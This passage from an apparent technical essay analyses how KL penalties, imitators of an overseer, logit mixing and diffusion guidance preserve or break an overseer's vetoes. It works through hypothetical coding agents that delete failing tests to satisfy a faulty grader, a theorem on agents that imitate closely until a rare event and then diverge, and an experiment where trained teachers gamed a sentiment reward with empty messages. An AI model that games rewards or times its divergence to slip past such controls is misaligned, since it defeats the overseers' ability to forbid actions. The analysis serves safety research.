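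Where developers do keep the penalty, the reference rarely represents an overseer. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) says the reference is usually a pretrained or fine-tuned language model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty then preserves that earlier model's habits, including the bad ones. If the reference in the coding example is m, which already deletes the test a quarter of the time, the best policy at β = 1 deletes it 91 percent of the time. With o as the reference and the same β, the best policy deletes it at most 0.005 percent of the time. For the penalty to enforce an overseer's vetoes, developers would have to build the reference from the overseer's own rules or decisions, and a reference that only imitates those decisions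 introduces its own errors.

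## When the overseer's policy is itself a learned imitation

Developers usually estimate the overseer's policy by training a model on examples of what the overseer did, but the examples never cover every situation. In the situations they miss, a model that accounts for its uncertainty gives some probability to actions the overseer would never take. Fine-tuning for reward can then turn that small probability into regular behaviour.

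### How averaging leaks a veto

A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of hypotheses about the overseer. Each hypothesis is a complete policy with a prior weight. Whenever the overseer acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. It predicts the next action by averaging:

i(y) = the sum, over all hypotheses h, of weight(h) · h(y)

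This is a linear pool of hypotheses about one overseer. As in any linear pool, an action gets zero probability only if every hypothesis with positive weight gives it zero. The imitation therefore loses the overseer's veto unless the imitator is completely certain of it.

In the coding example, the overseer's policy is o = (0.50, 0.20, 0.30, 0) for a careful fix, a quick patch, asking for help and deleting the test. Suppose the imitator has learned this policy and gives it a weight of 0.999. The other 0.001 goes to a hypothesis that matches o on every past project, so the past examples cannot rule it out, but under which the overseer always deletes failing tests in a new kind of project.

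When such a project arrives, the imitation gives the first deletion a probability of 0.001. A policy that always deletes the test therefore has a KL divergence of log(1/0.001) from the imitation at this step, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The imitation is then updated as if the deletion were evidence about the overseer. Only one hypothesis gave the deletion a nonzero probability, so that hypothesis now has all the weight, and later deletions add nothing to the 6.9 nats, however long the episode lasts. If the imitation instead gave deletion an independent probability of 0.001 at every decision, deleting a hundred tests would bring the total to about 690 nats.

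A one-time penalty is a weak deterrent when the policy can collect the reward repeatedly. Suppose the grader gives the four actions 1, 2, 0 and 5 points, and the penalty applies to the divergence over the whole episode, with β = 1. If the episode contains one failing test, the best policy deletes it 4.5 percent of the time. With two failing tests, it deletes both in 69 percent of episodes, and with three, all three in 99 percent. With the independent leak, the rate would stay at 4.5 percent per test regardless of the episode's length.

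An agent that only sampled from the imitation would delete tests in one episode in a thousand. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. The example is consistent with this claim because its harm comes from maximizing a faulty reward against the imitation.

### Why two small divergences guarantee nothing

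Training an imitator i on the actions of an overseer o makes KL(o||i) small, and fine-tuning a policy q with a penalty keeps KL(q||i) small. Cohen and colleagues point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this doesn't guarantee q is close to o, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

Their proof needs only two actions. The overseer o never deletes the test, while the imitation i and the fine-tuned policy q each delete it with probability ε/2, for some small ε. KL(q||i) is then zero and KL(o||i) is less than ε, but KL(q||o) is infinite. In the coding example, KL(o||i) is only 0.001 over an episode of any length, so the imitation looks almost perfect by the measure used in training. The policy that always deletes the test has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitation and an infinite KL divergence from the overseer.

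### Events that have never happened before

The weight of 0.001 in the example was an assumption. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a lower limit on such weights for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian learner that no computer can run exactly. Its hypotheses are all the programs that output predictions, and a program n bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−n).

The theorem concerns the moment when some event happens for the first time, such as the arrival of a task in a new programming language. From then on, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest achievable reward while its total divergence from the imitation stays below Δ bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Δ is the sum of four lengths:

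- the shortest program that computes the reward,
- the shortest program that recognizes the event,
- the shortest program for a number that combines the target reward with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far,
- a constant for the code that joins these parts and searches for a policy.

The proof pairs each program that predicts the overseer with a modified copy. The copy has an added instruction to switch, once the event has happened, to predicting the actions of a policy that reaches the target reward. The instruction adds at most Δ bits, so the copy's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no example before then can change the ratio of their weights. When the event happens, the modified copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking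 policy. The imitation therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ bits. With Δ = 10, the copies' share is about 0.001, as in the coding example.

Δ does not depend on how well the overseer behaves. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step T is itself an event, and it is simple when T has a short description, as some enormous numbers such as 10^(10^10) do. An agent can copy the imitation with almost no divergence until such a step, then use its whole divergence budget.

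The theorem proves that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. It also doesn't prove that near-maximal reward would be harmful, which is a separate assumption about flawed rewards. The size of Δ also matters. A 100-byte program has 800 bits, or about 555 nats, and a budget of 20 nats could rule out a policy that requires that much divergence. But an allowance of 0.1 nats per decision adds up to 555 nats after about 5,500 decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

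### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without fine-tuning for dialogue, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. The agent had a divergence budget for the whole episode, and one trained output set the share of the remaining budget to spend on the next token.

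They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others. The agents with 20 nats learned to send empty messages, to which the simulated student replied with empty messages. The classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, and many such replies fit into one episode. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. The agents with 10 nats couldn't switch spacing or guarantee silence within their budget, but they used nearly all of it to move the conversation toward silence.

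Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length and kept the same budget, the average divergence per token fell by half, but empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

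GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents over 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

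The experiment left parts of the argument untested. Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal. Silence was probably optimal in this experiment, but it is simple for other reasons. The experiment also did not involve an unprecedented event or an explicitly Bayesian imitator.

There was also no true overseer's policy to compare with, so the claim that silence was unlike the demonstrators rests on an estimate. Ten nats are enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." That seems reasonable for real lessons. But Mixtral was trained on many kinds of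 text, and if runs of blank lines are common in them, some of the probability it assigns to silence may be accurate.

A reply to Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong compares the result to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier fail. It suggests penalizing divergence at several scales, such as single tokens and a summary of the whole conversation, though it says the idea still needs testing. The summary could help because a lesson spent in silence should look odd when summarized.

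Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a predictive model. Many developers have since dropped the penalty. Some of them, cited in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that letting a model move far from its starting point is acceptable when it improves reasoning.

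### Taking the minimum over plausible hypotheses

To stop the leak, Cohen and colleagues replace the average with a minimum. They use an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed for learning from a demonstrator in a world that never resets. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Each action then gets the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it:

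p(y) = the minimum, over all kept hypotheses h, of h(y)

These probabilities form a minimum pool, so they add up to less than one whenever the kept hypotheses disagree. The remaining probability is the chance that the system asks the overseer to choose the action.

For example, suppose the imitator keeps the true policy o and a rival, (0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.05). The minimum is (0.40, 0.20, 0.25, 0), which adds up to 0.85, so the system queries the overseer 15 percent of the time. It asks for help in another 25 percent of cases because both hypotheses predict that the overseer would. Deletion has zero probability because one plausible hypothesis assigns it none.

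In the earlier case, where a hypothesis with weight 0.001 predicted constant deletion, any α above 0.001 discards that hypothesis. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps both hypotheses. They predict no action in common, so the imitator always queries the overseer, whose first answer refutes the wrong hypothesis.

The proof that this imitation is at least as strict as the true overseer takes three steps. Suppose o is among the kept hypotheses. A minimum never exceeds any of its members, so p(y) ≤ o(y) for every output y. For any policy q, the log-ratio log( q(y)/p(y) ) is then at least log( q(y)/o(y) ), and averaging over the outputs of q gives

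KL(q||p) ≥ KL(q||o)

Any policy within a given divergence budget of p is therefore within the same budget of the overseer. If the overseer gives an output zero probability, so does p, and no policy within a finite budget can produce that output. The hard veto therefore holds even though the imitator is not certain of it. For soft vetoes, the only guarantee is the protection that a penalty for diverging from the true overseer would give.

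The fine-tuned policy also needs the option of not acting. In the example with the rival hypothesis, if it had to choose an action every time, even the closest possible policy, p rescaled, would use −log 0.85, or about 0.16 nats, of its budget per decision. A budget of 10 nats would run out after about 60 decisions. Cohen and colleagues let the policy decline to choose, ideally by handing the decision to the overseer. They suggest giving interrupted episodes zero utility, so that the policy acts whenever its budget allows.

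### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee depends on the true policy staying among the kept hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this holds at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of the true policy. They also bound the queries. If θ is the probability of a query at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

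A · ( 24/w + 12 ) / α³

Queries must therefore become rarer, but they need not stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the system would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and never stop making them.

The bound is enormous for realistic values. With four actions, a prior weight of one in a million and a 1 percent risk of losing the true policy, α is 10^(−8) and the bound is about 10^32. Actual performance can be far better. In a simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10^(−14). Over 32,768 steps it made 487 queries on average, about 4 percent of the recommendations. Clients would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none left in 20 runs.

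The queries also weaken the protection against unlikely events. At each step, the system takes an action on its own with probability at most o(y), or takes it after a query with probability θ · o(y), so the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the overseer alone. These factors multiply over many steps, so a long sequence of actions can become much more likely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event's probability still approaches zero as its probability under the overseer does, but their bound shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm. Events that are impossible under the overseer stay impossible as long as the true policy is among the kept hypotheses.

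Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the imitator, discussed how many queries the imitator makes. One described a case in which each false hypothesis makes its mistake at a different moment, so each query eliminates only one hypothesis and the number of queries grows like 1/w. A reply defending the post said that real data would normally eliminate many hypotheses at once, until the main rivals to the truth were hypotheses that predict correctly up to some chosen moment, like the twins in the theorem on unprecedented events.

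Another commenter sketched a method that needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries when the choices are yes/no and the overseer is predictable. Here ε is an upper limit on the total weight of harmful hypotheses, and δ is a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The system acts when the hypotheses for one answer outweigh those for the other by more than ε, and otherwise asks the overseer. The method saves many queries if ε/δ is modest, but one participant thought the ratio could be 2^100 or more.

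Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large language model. The imitator needs posterior weights for a huge set of hypotheses, while ordinary training produces one model. An ensemble of separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses the imitator keeps, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. If every member wrongly assigns a high probability to the overseer deleting a test, the minimum of those probabilities will also be high, and the imitator could delete the test. Even the exact version assumes that the overseer's true policy is one of the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings.

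### Later attempts

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, pick one policy that fits the demonstrations instead of weighing all the hypotheses. They also pick a small set of "validators", which are other policies that fit the demonstrations. The agent follows the chosen policy while every validator agrees with it and stops at the first disagreement. The method selects the validators using recordings that show the situations the overseer faced in the new environment but not the overseer's actions.

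A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. If K validators and one rival hypothesis are drawn at random from the same distribution, the rival is the first to disagree with the chosen policy at most one time in K + 1. By a result from game theory, a single distribution of validator sets achieves this bound against every rival. With 99 validators, a given rival would disagree before all of them in at most 1 percent of the recordings. When the overseer's policy is deterministic and the total loss in an episode is bounded, longer episodes do not require more demonstrations. The guarantees weaken only gradually when no available policy matches the overseer exactly. But they limit the expected loss before stopping, so a small chance of a forbidden action remains. They also cover an agent that only imitates, and an agent trained for reward could steer into situations that are not in the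 recordings.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, do not use a posterior. Their agent uses a distance measure to detect when a situation is unlike those it has seen, and then asks a mentor. They prove that the query rate and the average shortfall from the mentor's reward both approach zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. Progress can be slow, because the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

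Staying close to what an overseer might do also limits what an AI system can achieve. One LessWrong reply to Cohen and colleagues objects that the plan stops working when someone wants the system to do something the overseer could not. Another notes that people can recognize and reward a cure for malaria without being able to take the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman but not catastrophic.

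Other proposals apply the pessimism to outcomes instead of to the overseer's policy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which inspired the pessimistic imitator, describes a reward-seeking agent that can ask a mentor for help. It argues informally that such an agent should outperform some mentors, which a pure imitator would not. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio et al. (2025) bound the chance that an action causes harm by searching for cautious but plausible hypotheses about the world. A system could use these bounds to reject dangerous actions, but the paper leaves open how to turn them into practical guardrails.

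*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that considers very large losses possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids novel schemes that might lead to such a loss. A safe mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.

The reward model can also be made pessimistic, an approach already used with language models. In the experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained on a reward model that had been trained to avoid overestimates did better without the penalty. Training without the penalty uses no reference policy, so an action the overseer forbids stays rare only if the reward model scores it low enough.

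## Combining at generation time: mixed logits and guidance

A system can also leave two trained models unchanged and merge their distributions each time it picks a token. Most such methods take a weighted sum of the models' logits. Positive weights that add up to one give an ordinary geometric pool. Many popular methods make one of the weights negative, and an action that the overseer almost rules out can then become the most likely one.

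### Adding logits

A logit is a log-probability up to a constant, so weighting the overseer's logits by w and the model's by 1 − w gives the geometric pool of their next-token distributions. Adding the logits without weighting them gives o(y) · m(y), rescaled, which is the multiplicative pool with a uniform base. A developer who means to average the logits but forgets to halve the sum gets this second rule, and a policy more concentrated on the tokens that the average already favors.

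### Changing the KL penalty after training

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use mixed logits to imitate a model trained with a different KL penalty. Suppose training with coefficient β turned the reference policy o into m. At the optimum, m(y) is proportional to o(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so the ratio m(y)/o(y) reveals exp(r(y)/β) up to a constant. Training with β/λ would have produced a policy proportional to

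o(y) · exp( λ · r(y)/β )

and replacing the exponential with the ratio turns this into

o(y) · ( m(y)/o(y) )^λ = o(y)^(1 − λ) · m(y)^λ

Every penalty strength therefore corresponds to a geometric pool of the same two policies, with weight λ on the trained model, so one can change the strength without knowing the reward or retraining.

The algorithm runs both models on the prompt and the text so far, adds λ times the trained model's logits to 1 − λ times the reference's, samples a token from the softmax of the sum, and repeats until the reply ends. The identity holds for whole replies, but the algorithm applies it one token at a time, so the match is only approximate. Running two models also doubles the time and memory needed for generation. Averaging the networks' parameters avoids this doubling but works less well. Liu and colleagues suggest using the algorithm to find a good penalty and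 then retraining once at that value.

They tested the approximation on summaries of Reddit posts, with λ between 0.5 and 10. Another language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixed models and models retrained at the matching penalty had similar win rates, even with λ above 1, and at some of those higher values they beat the original model.

A weight above 1 weakens the penalty, which is risky for a soft veto. With the faulty grader from the coding example and an overseer who deletes the test one time in a million, training at β = 1 leaves the probability of deletion at 0.00005. Mixing with λ = 4 raises it to 0.44, the same as training at β = 0.25 would.

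In some applications, the trained model represents the overseer better than the reference does. When Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card, the reference (λ = 0) gave instructions and the trained model (λ = 1) refused. At λ = 1/6, the reply condemned crime and then gave a general overview of the method. At λ = 10, the reply was still a refusal, but words ran together and the text started to become incoherent.

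### Extensions to training and to image models

Training a single model to reproduce the mixture removes the need to run two models. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model for 200 steps to match a mixture of its original next-token distribution and that of DeepScaleR. Other developers had trained DeepScaleR from the same original model to reason better and more briefly. The table shows percentage accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and the reduction in the number of tokens.

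| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34% |
| Trained on mixture, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37% |
| Trained on mixture, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51% |
| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 55% |
| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.6 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 60% |

Each repetition mixes the original model with the latest result, so the weights multiply. If training matched its targets exactly, the last two rows would correspond to λ = 4 and λ = 8. But the model in the last row is far less accurate than the one trained once at λ = 10, so errors in matching the target seem to build up with each repetition.

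In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) keep λ adjustable within one network. They copy its first layer, train only the copy on human preferences, and send each input through both versions before mixing the logits. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the win rate on a test of open-ended requests from 8 to 50 percent. But over the same range, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82 to 66 percent, and the score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.0 to 5.6 out of 10.

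Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, apply the same identity to each step, where a model's distribution over the slightly cleaner image is approximately Gaussian. The geometric pool of two Gaussians is again Gaussian. Let the reference have mean μ_o and variance v_o, and the trained model μ_m and v_m. The pool's variance v and mean μ then satisfy

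1/v = (1 − λ)/v_o + λ/v_m

μ = v · ( (1 − λ) · μ_o/v_o + λ · μ_m/v_m )

The pooled variance v is always positive for λ between 0 and 1, but it may not be for λ above 1. If the reference's variance is half the trained model's, 1/v reaches zero at λ = 2, and no pooled distribution exists for λ ≥ 2. If the two variances are equal, the formula works for every λ, and a weight above 1 moves the mean past the trained model's.

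In tests with the image generator SDXL, Manujith and colleagues compared the method with models trained separately at the matching penalties. For λ up to 1, scores from a model of human preferences differed by 0.0004 on average, while the standard deviation among the scores was 0.0014. Images deteriorated when λ was well above 1.

### Methods with a negative weight

When λ is greater than 1, the reference has a negative weight. Several methods use negative weights on purpose, to push the output away from one of the models. *DExperts* (2021) starts from an ordinary language model p and adds an expert e, which models text with a wanted property, and an anti-expert a, which models text with an unwanted one, such as toxicity. It adds α times the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits to those of p, which gives

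p(y) · ( e(y)/a(y) )^α / Z

This is a geometric pool with weights 1, α and −α.

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, contrasts a model's output for a given prompt with its output for no prompt. It aims at the distribution

conditional(y)^γ · unconditional(y)^(1 − γ) / Z

where the guidance weight γ (gamma) is usually above 1. Ho and Salimans showed that raising the weight trades the diversity of images for their quality. Language models can use the same formula. A developer could run a coding agent with and without the overseer's rules in its prompt and set γ above 1 to strengthen the rules' effect.

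Contrastive decoding compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur". It scores each token by the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's, then searches for text with a high total score instead of sampling from a pooled distribution.

A pool with a negative weight keeps two properties of geometric pools if its weights add up to one. The pool equals the models when they are identical, and shared evidence has the same effect whether it is applied before or after pooling. Contrastive decoding uses weights of 1 and −1, which add up to zero. When its two models agree completely, every token gets a score of zero, so the scores give no basis for choosing among tokens.

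### What a negative weight does to vetoes

Let a be the policy with the positive weight λ, above 1, and b the policy with the negative weight 1 − λ. The pool can be written as

pool(y) = a(y) · ( a(y)/b(y) )^(λ − 1) / Z

If a(y) is zero and b(y) is positive, the pool gives y zero probability, so a can still veto y. If b(y) is very small, dividing by it makes the pooled probability large. If b(y) is zero and a(y) is positive, y gets infinite weight and the pool is undefined.

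Suppose the overseer is the reference and the mixing weight on the model is 1.5. The overseer's probabilities are then raised to the power −0.5, so a one-in-a-million probability of deletion becomes a factor of 1,000. A stricter overseer that assigns deletion a probability of one in a billion would contribute a factor of about 32,000. The table shows the effect in the coding example.

| | Careful fix | Quick patch | Ask for help | Delete the test |
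|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's policy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.000001 |
| Model's policy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Weight 1.5 on model, −0.5 on overseer | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.993 |
| Weight 1.5 on overseer, −0.5 on model | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.000000001 |

When the overseer is the reference, the system deletes the test 99 percent of the time, though the model alone would delete it only 25 percent of the time.

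The factor of 1,000 is less harmful when the model was trained from the overseer's policy with a KL penalty. In the earlier example with β = 1, the trained model's probability of deletion is 0.00005. Raising this to the power 1.5 nearly cancels the factor, so the pooled probability is about 0.0003. The factor becomes dangerous when the model's small probabilities don't derive from the overseer's, for example because its developers started from another model.

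Giving the overseer the positive weight protects the soft veto. The factor Z is the average of (o(y)/m(y))^(λ − 1) under the overseer's policy. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is (λ − 1) · KL(o||m). This is never negative, so Z is at least 1. If the overseer gives an output no more probability than the model does, the combined policy therefore gives it at most the overseer's probability. The probability of deletion falls from one in a million to about one in a billion.

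This guarantee does not cover outputs that are less likely under the model's policy than under the overseer's. The probability of asking for help rises from 0.30 to 0.48 because the model seldom asks, and that increase may be welcome. But suppose a fifth action, running a garbled command, has a probability of one in a million under the overseer's policy and one in a trillion under the model's. With weights of 1.5 on the overseer's policy and −0.5 on the model's, the combined policy gives it a probability of about 0.0007, roughly 660 times the overseer's. With weights of 3 and −2, the system runs the garbled command almost every time.

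### The plausibility cutoff

Contrastive decoding has the same weakness, since a token that the expert considers absurd can score well if the amateur considers it more absurd still. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) therefore removes implausible tokens before comparing the models. As *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) writes the rule, a token stays in the running only if

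expert(y) ≥ α · ( the expert's highest probability for any token )

for a chosen fraction α. All other tokens get a score of minus infinity, which no low probability under the amateur can offset.

Suppose the overseer is the expert and the model is the amateur. Without a cutoff, the garbled command has the highest score, log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Asking for help scores 1.8, a careful fix 0.5 and a quick patch −0.7. A cutoff with α = 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.05. This removes both the garbled command and deletion, which restores the veto. The method then picks asking for help on every such task, although the overseer asks in only three cases out of ten.

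Like top-p sampling, it can also remove rare actions that the overseer wants to keep.

The cutoff must come from the overseer's policy, whether the overseer's weight is positive or negative. If the model is the expert and the overseer the amateur, a cutoff based on the model's highest probability, 0.40, is 0.04. Deletion, at 0.25, passes this cutoff and then gets the highest score. A cutoff based on the overseer's probabilities removes deletion, and the pool with weight 1.5 on the model becomes about (0.28, 0.69, 0.02, 0). The system has to remove deletion from the list of candidates, because setting its probability to zero in o would give it infinite weight here. Setting it to zero works when the overseer's weight is positive.

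### Why guided diffusion misses its target

For image models, even a correct pooling formula doesn't settle what the system will produce, because the usual sampler doesn't generate the pooled distribution. A diffusion model learns the score at each noise level, meaning the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy image rises fastest. Following the score while lowering the noise leads back to a clean image. At every level, guidance replaces the score with

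γ · conditional score + (1 − γ) · unconditional score

This is the score of a pool of two noised distributions. To sample from the intended pool of clean-image distributions, the sampler would need the score of that pool after adding noise to it. The two scores differ because adding noise averages nearby values of a distribution, whereas pooling multiplies powers of probabilities, and the order of these operations changes the result.

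The order of pooling and adding noise changes the result. Suppose the conditional distribution is Gaussian with variance 1, the unconditional one is Gaussian with the same mean and variance 2, and γ = 3. The pool of the clean distributions has variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises this to 1.5. Adding the noise first gives distributions with variances 2 and 3, and their pool has variance 1.2. A sampler that pools the noised distributions therefore works from too narrow a distribution at that noise level.

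Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved this Gaussian case exactly for two standard samplers. DDPM adds some fresh noise at each step, and DDIM is deterministic after its random start. Without guidance they generate the same distribution. With guidance, the variances of their outputs differ from each other and from the target:

| Guidance weight γ | Intended pool | DDPM | DDIM |
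|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Bradley and Nakkiran also proved that, in the limit of very small steps, each step of guided DDPM combines ordinary denoising toward the conditional distribution with a small random move toward a pool of the noised distributions. The pool's guidance weight is 2γ − 1, so γ = 3 gives a weight of 5.

The mismatch can matter even when guidance should have no effect. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, consider two equally common classes of data that never overlap. Within one class, the unconditional probability is half the conditional one, so weighting by any power of their ratio changes nothing after rescaling, and the intended pool is the same for every γ. Yet as γ grows, the generated samples concentrate near the edge of the class farthest from the other class. This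 happens because the two classes do overlap at high noise levels, where guidance pushes the sample away from the other class. The sample moves past the edge of its own class and returns only as the noise disappears.

In the one-dimensional case that Chidambaram and colleagues analyze, samples generated with exact scores end inside the class, so a hard veto on everything outside it holds. Errors in the learned scores can break the veto. For any error level above zero, they construct a case in which strong enough guidance almost always produces an output outside both classes, where neither distribution gave any probability. The guidance needed for this grows only about as fast as the square root of log log(1/ε), where ε bounds the squared error. Reducing ε from 10^(−6) to 10^(−100) raises that expression by less than half, so training more accurate models gives little extra protection in such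 cases. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend the largest guidance weight at which the sampling path does not swing out and come back.

### What guidance costs in alignment and diversity

In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) measure how far guided samples fall short of the intended pool. Let a be the conditional distribution and b the unconditional one. The gain of a distribution q is how much it raises the average of log(a(y)/b(y)) over ordinary conditional sampling, and its divergence is KL(q||a). With s = γ − 1, the intended pool is the optimum of KL-regularized fine-tuning with a as the reference, log(a(y)/b(y)) as the reward and β = 1/s, so no other distribution with the same divergence achieves as much gain. Each further unit of gain adds s units of divergence, so stronger guidance improves alignment with the prompt but adds more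 divergence for each further improvement.

The actual sampler pays more than this minimum. For images of zebras from the model DiT-XL/2, Metzer and colleagues estimate the following costs, in nats, assuming that the model's denoising is exact:

| Guidance weight γ | Cost of guided samples | Cost of a pool with the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | at least 43 | 11 |

If the conditional distribution stood for an overseer's policy, a divergence of 3.9 nats would be enough for the model to routinely do something the overseer does one time in 49. At 10.1 nats, the model could routinely do something the overseer does one time in 24,000.

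Other samplers can reduce the waste, though not reliably. Across six image classes, the gain from adaptive projected guidance ranged from 15 percent less to 19 percent more than that from standard guidance at the same cost. On three prompts for the newer FLUX.2 models, its gain was about 20 to 30 percent larger at comparable guidance weights.

Guidance also narrows the range of images. Metzer and colleagues measure coverage loss as the divergence from the unconditional distribution, and prove that guidance increases it by exactly the gain plus the cost. One FLUX.2 model's pictures of corgis in space all showed the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy at γ = 6.25, a setting recommended for that model. Pictures of houses still varied in building and framing at γ = 13.

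Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain which images remain after this narrowing. They model the conditional distribution as several Gaussian clusters and the unconditional one as a single Gaussian, since unconditional models tend to capture less detail, and derive the guided distribution exactly. Guidance moves each cluster γ times as far from the common centre, which exaggerates the cluster's features. It also concentrates probability around the image that the sampler would produce if its initial noise were zero. This concentration has a limit that does not depend on γ, so the distribution never collapses to a single point.

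To test the prediction, they looked for prompts that produce two kinds of image, such as an animal facing left or right. Of 54 candidates, 29 produced both kinds often enough. For each prompt, they generated images from the same 512 random starts at guidance weights from 1 to 12. Among the prompts that split nearly evenly, they looked at the five with the largest shifts. In those five, the share of images resembling the zero-noise result grew with the guidance weight, but some of the other kind remained at the highest weight. An overseer who accepts both options equally would get mostly one of them, for a reason unrelated to their preferences. Developers routinely train single networks to imitate guided samplers, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that those networks reproduce the skew.

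## Combining token by token or over whole outputs

In text generation, as in guided diffusion, combining two models at every step usually produces a different distribution from combining them over complete outputs. An overseer's prohibitions usually concern complete actions, such as deleting a test, so the choice between these methods affects whether a veto holds.

A whole-output pool applies the pooling rule to o(y) and m(y) for every complete output y and rescales once. A token-level pool applies the same rule to the two next-token distributions, rescales, samples a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Most systems, including those that mix logits, work at the token level because there are infinitely many strings and nobody can add up their pooled probabilities to find Z.

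### A shared first step without a shared second step

Suppose a coding agent works in two steps, each representing a token. It first opens the source file or the test file, and both policies choose each file half the time. After opening the source file, both always fix the bug. After opening the test file, the overseer always adds a comment about the failure, and the model always deletes the test.

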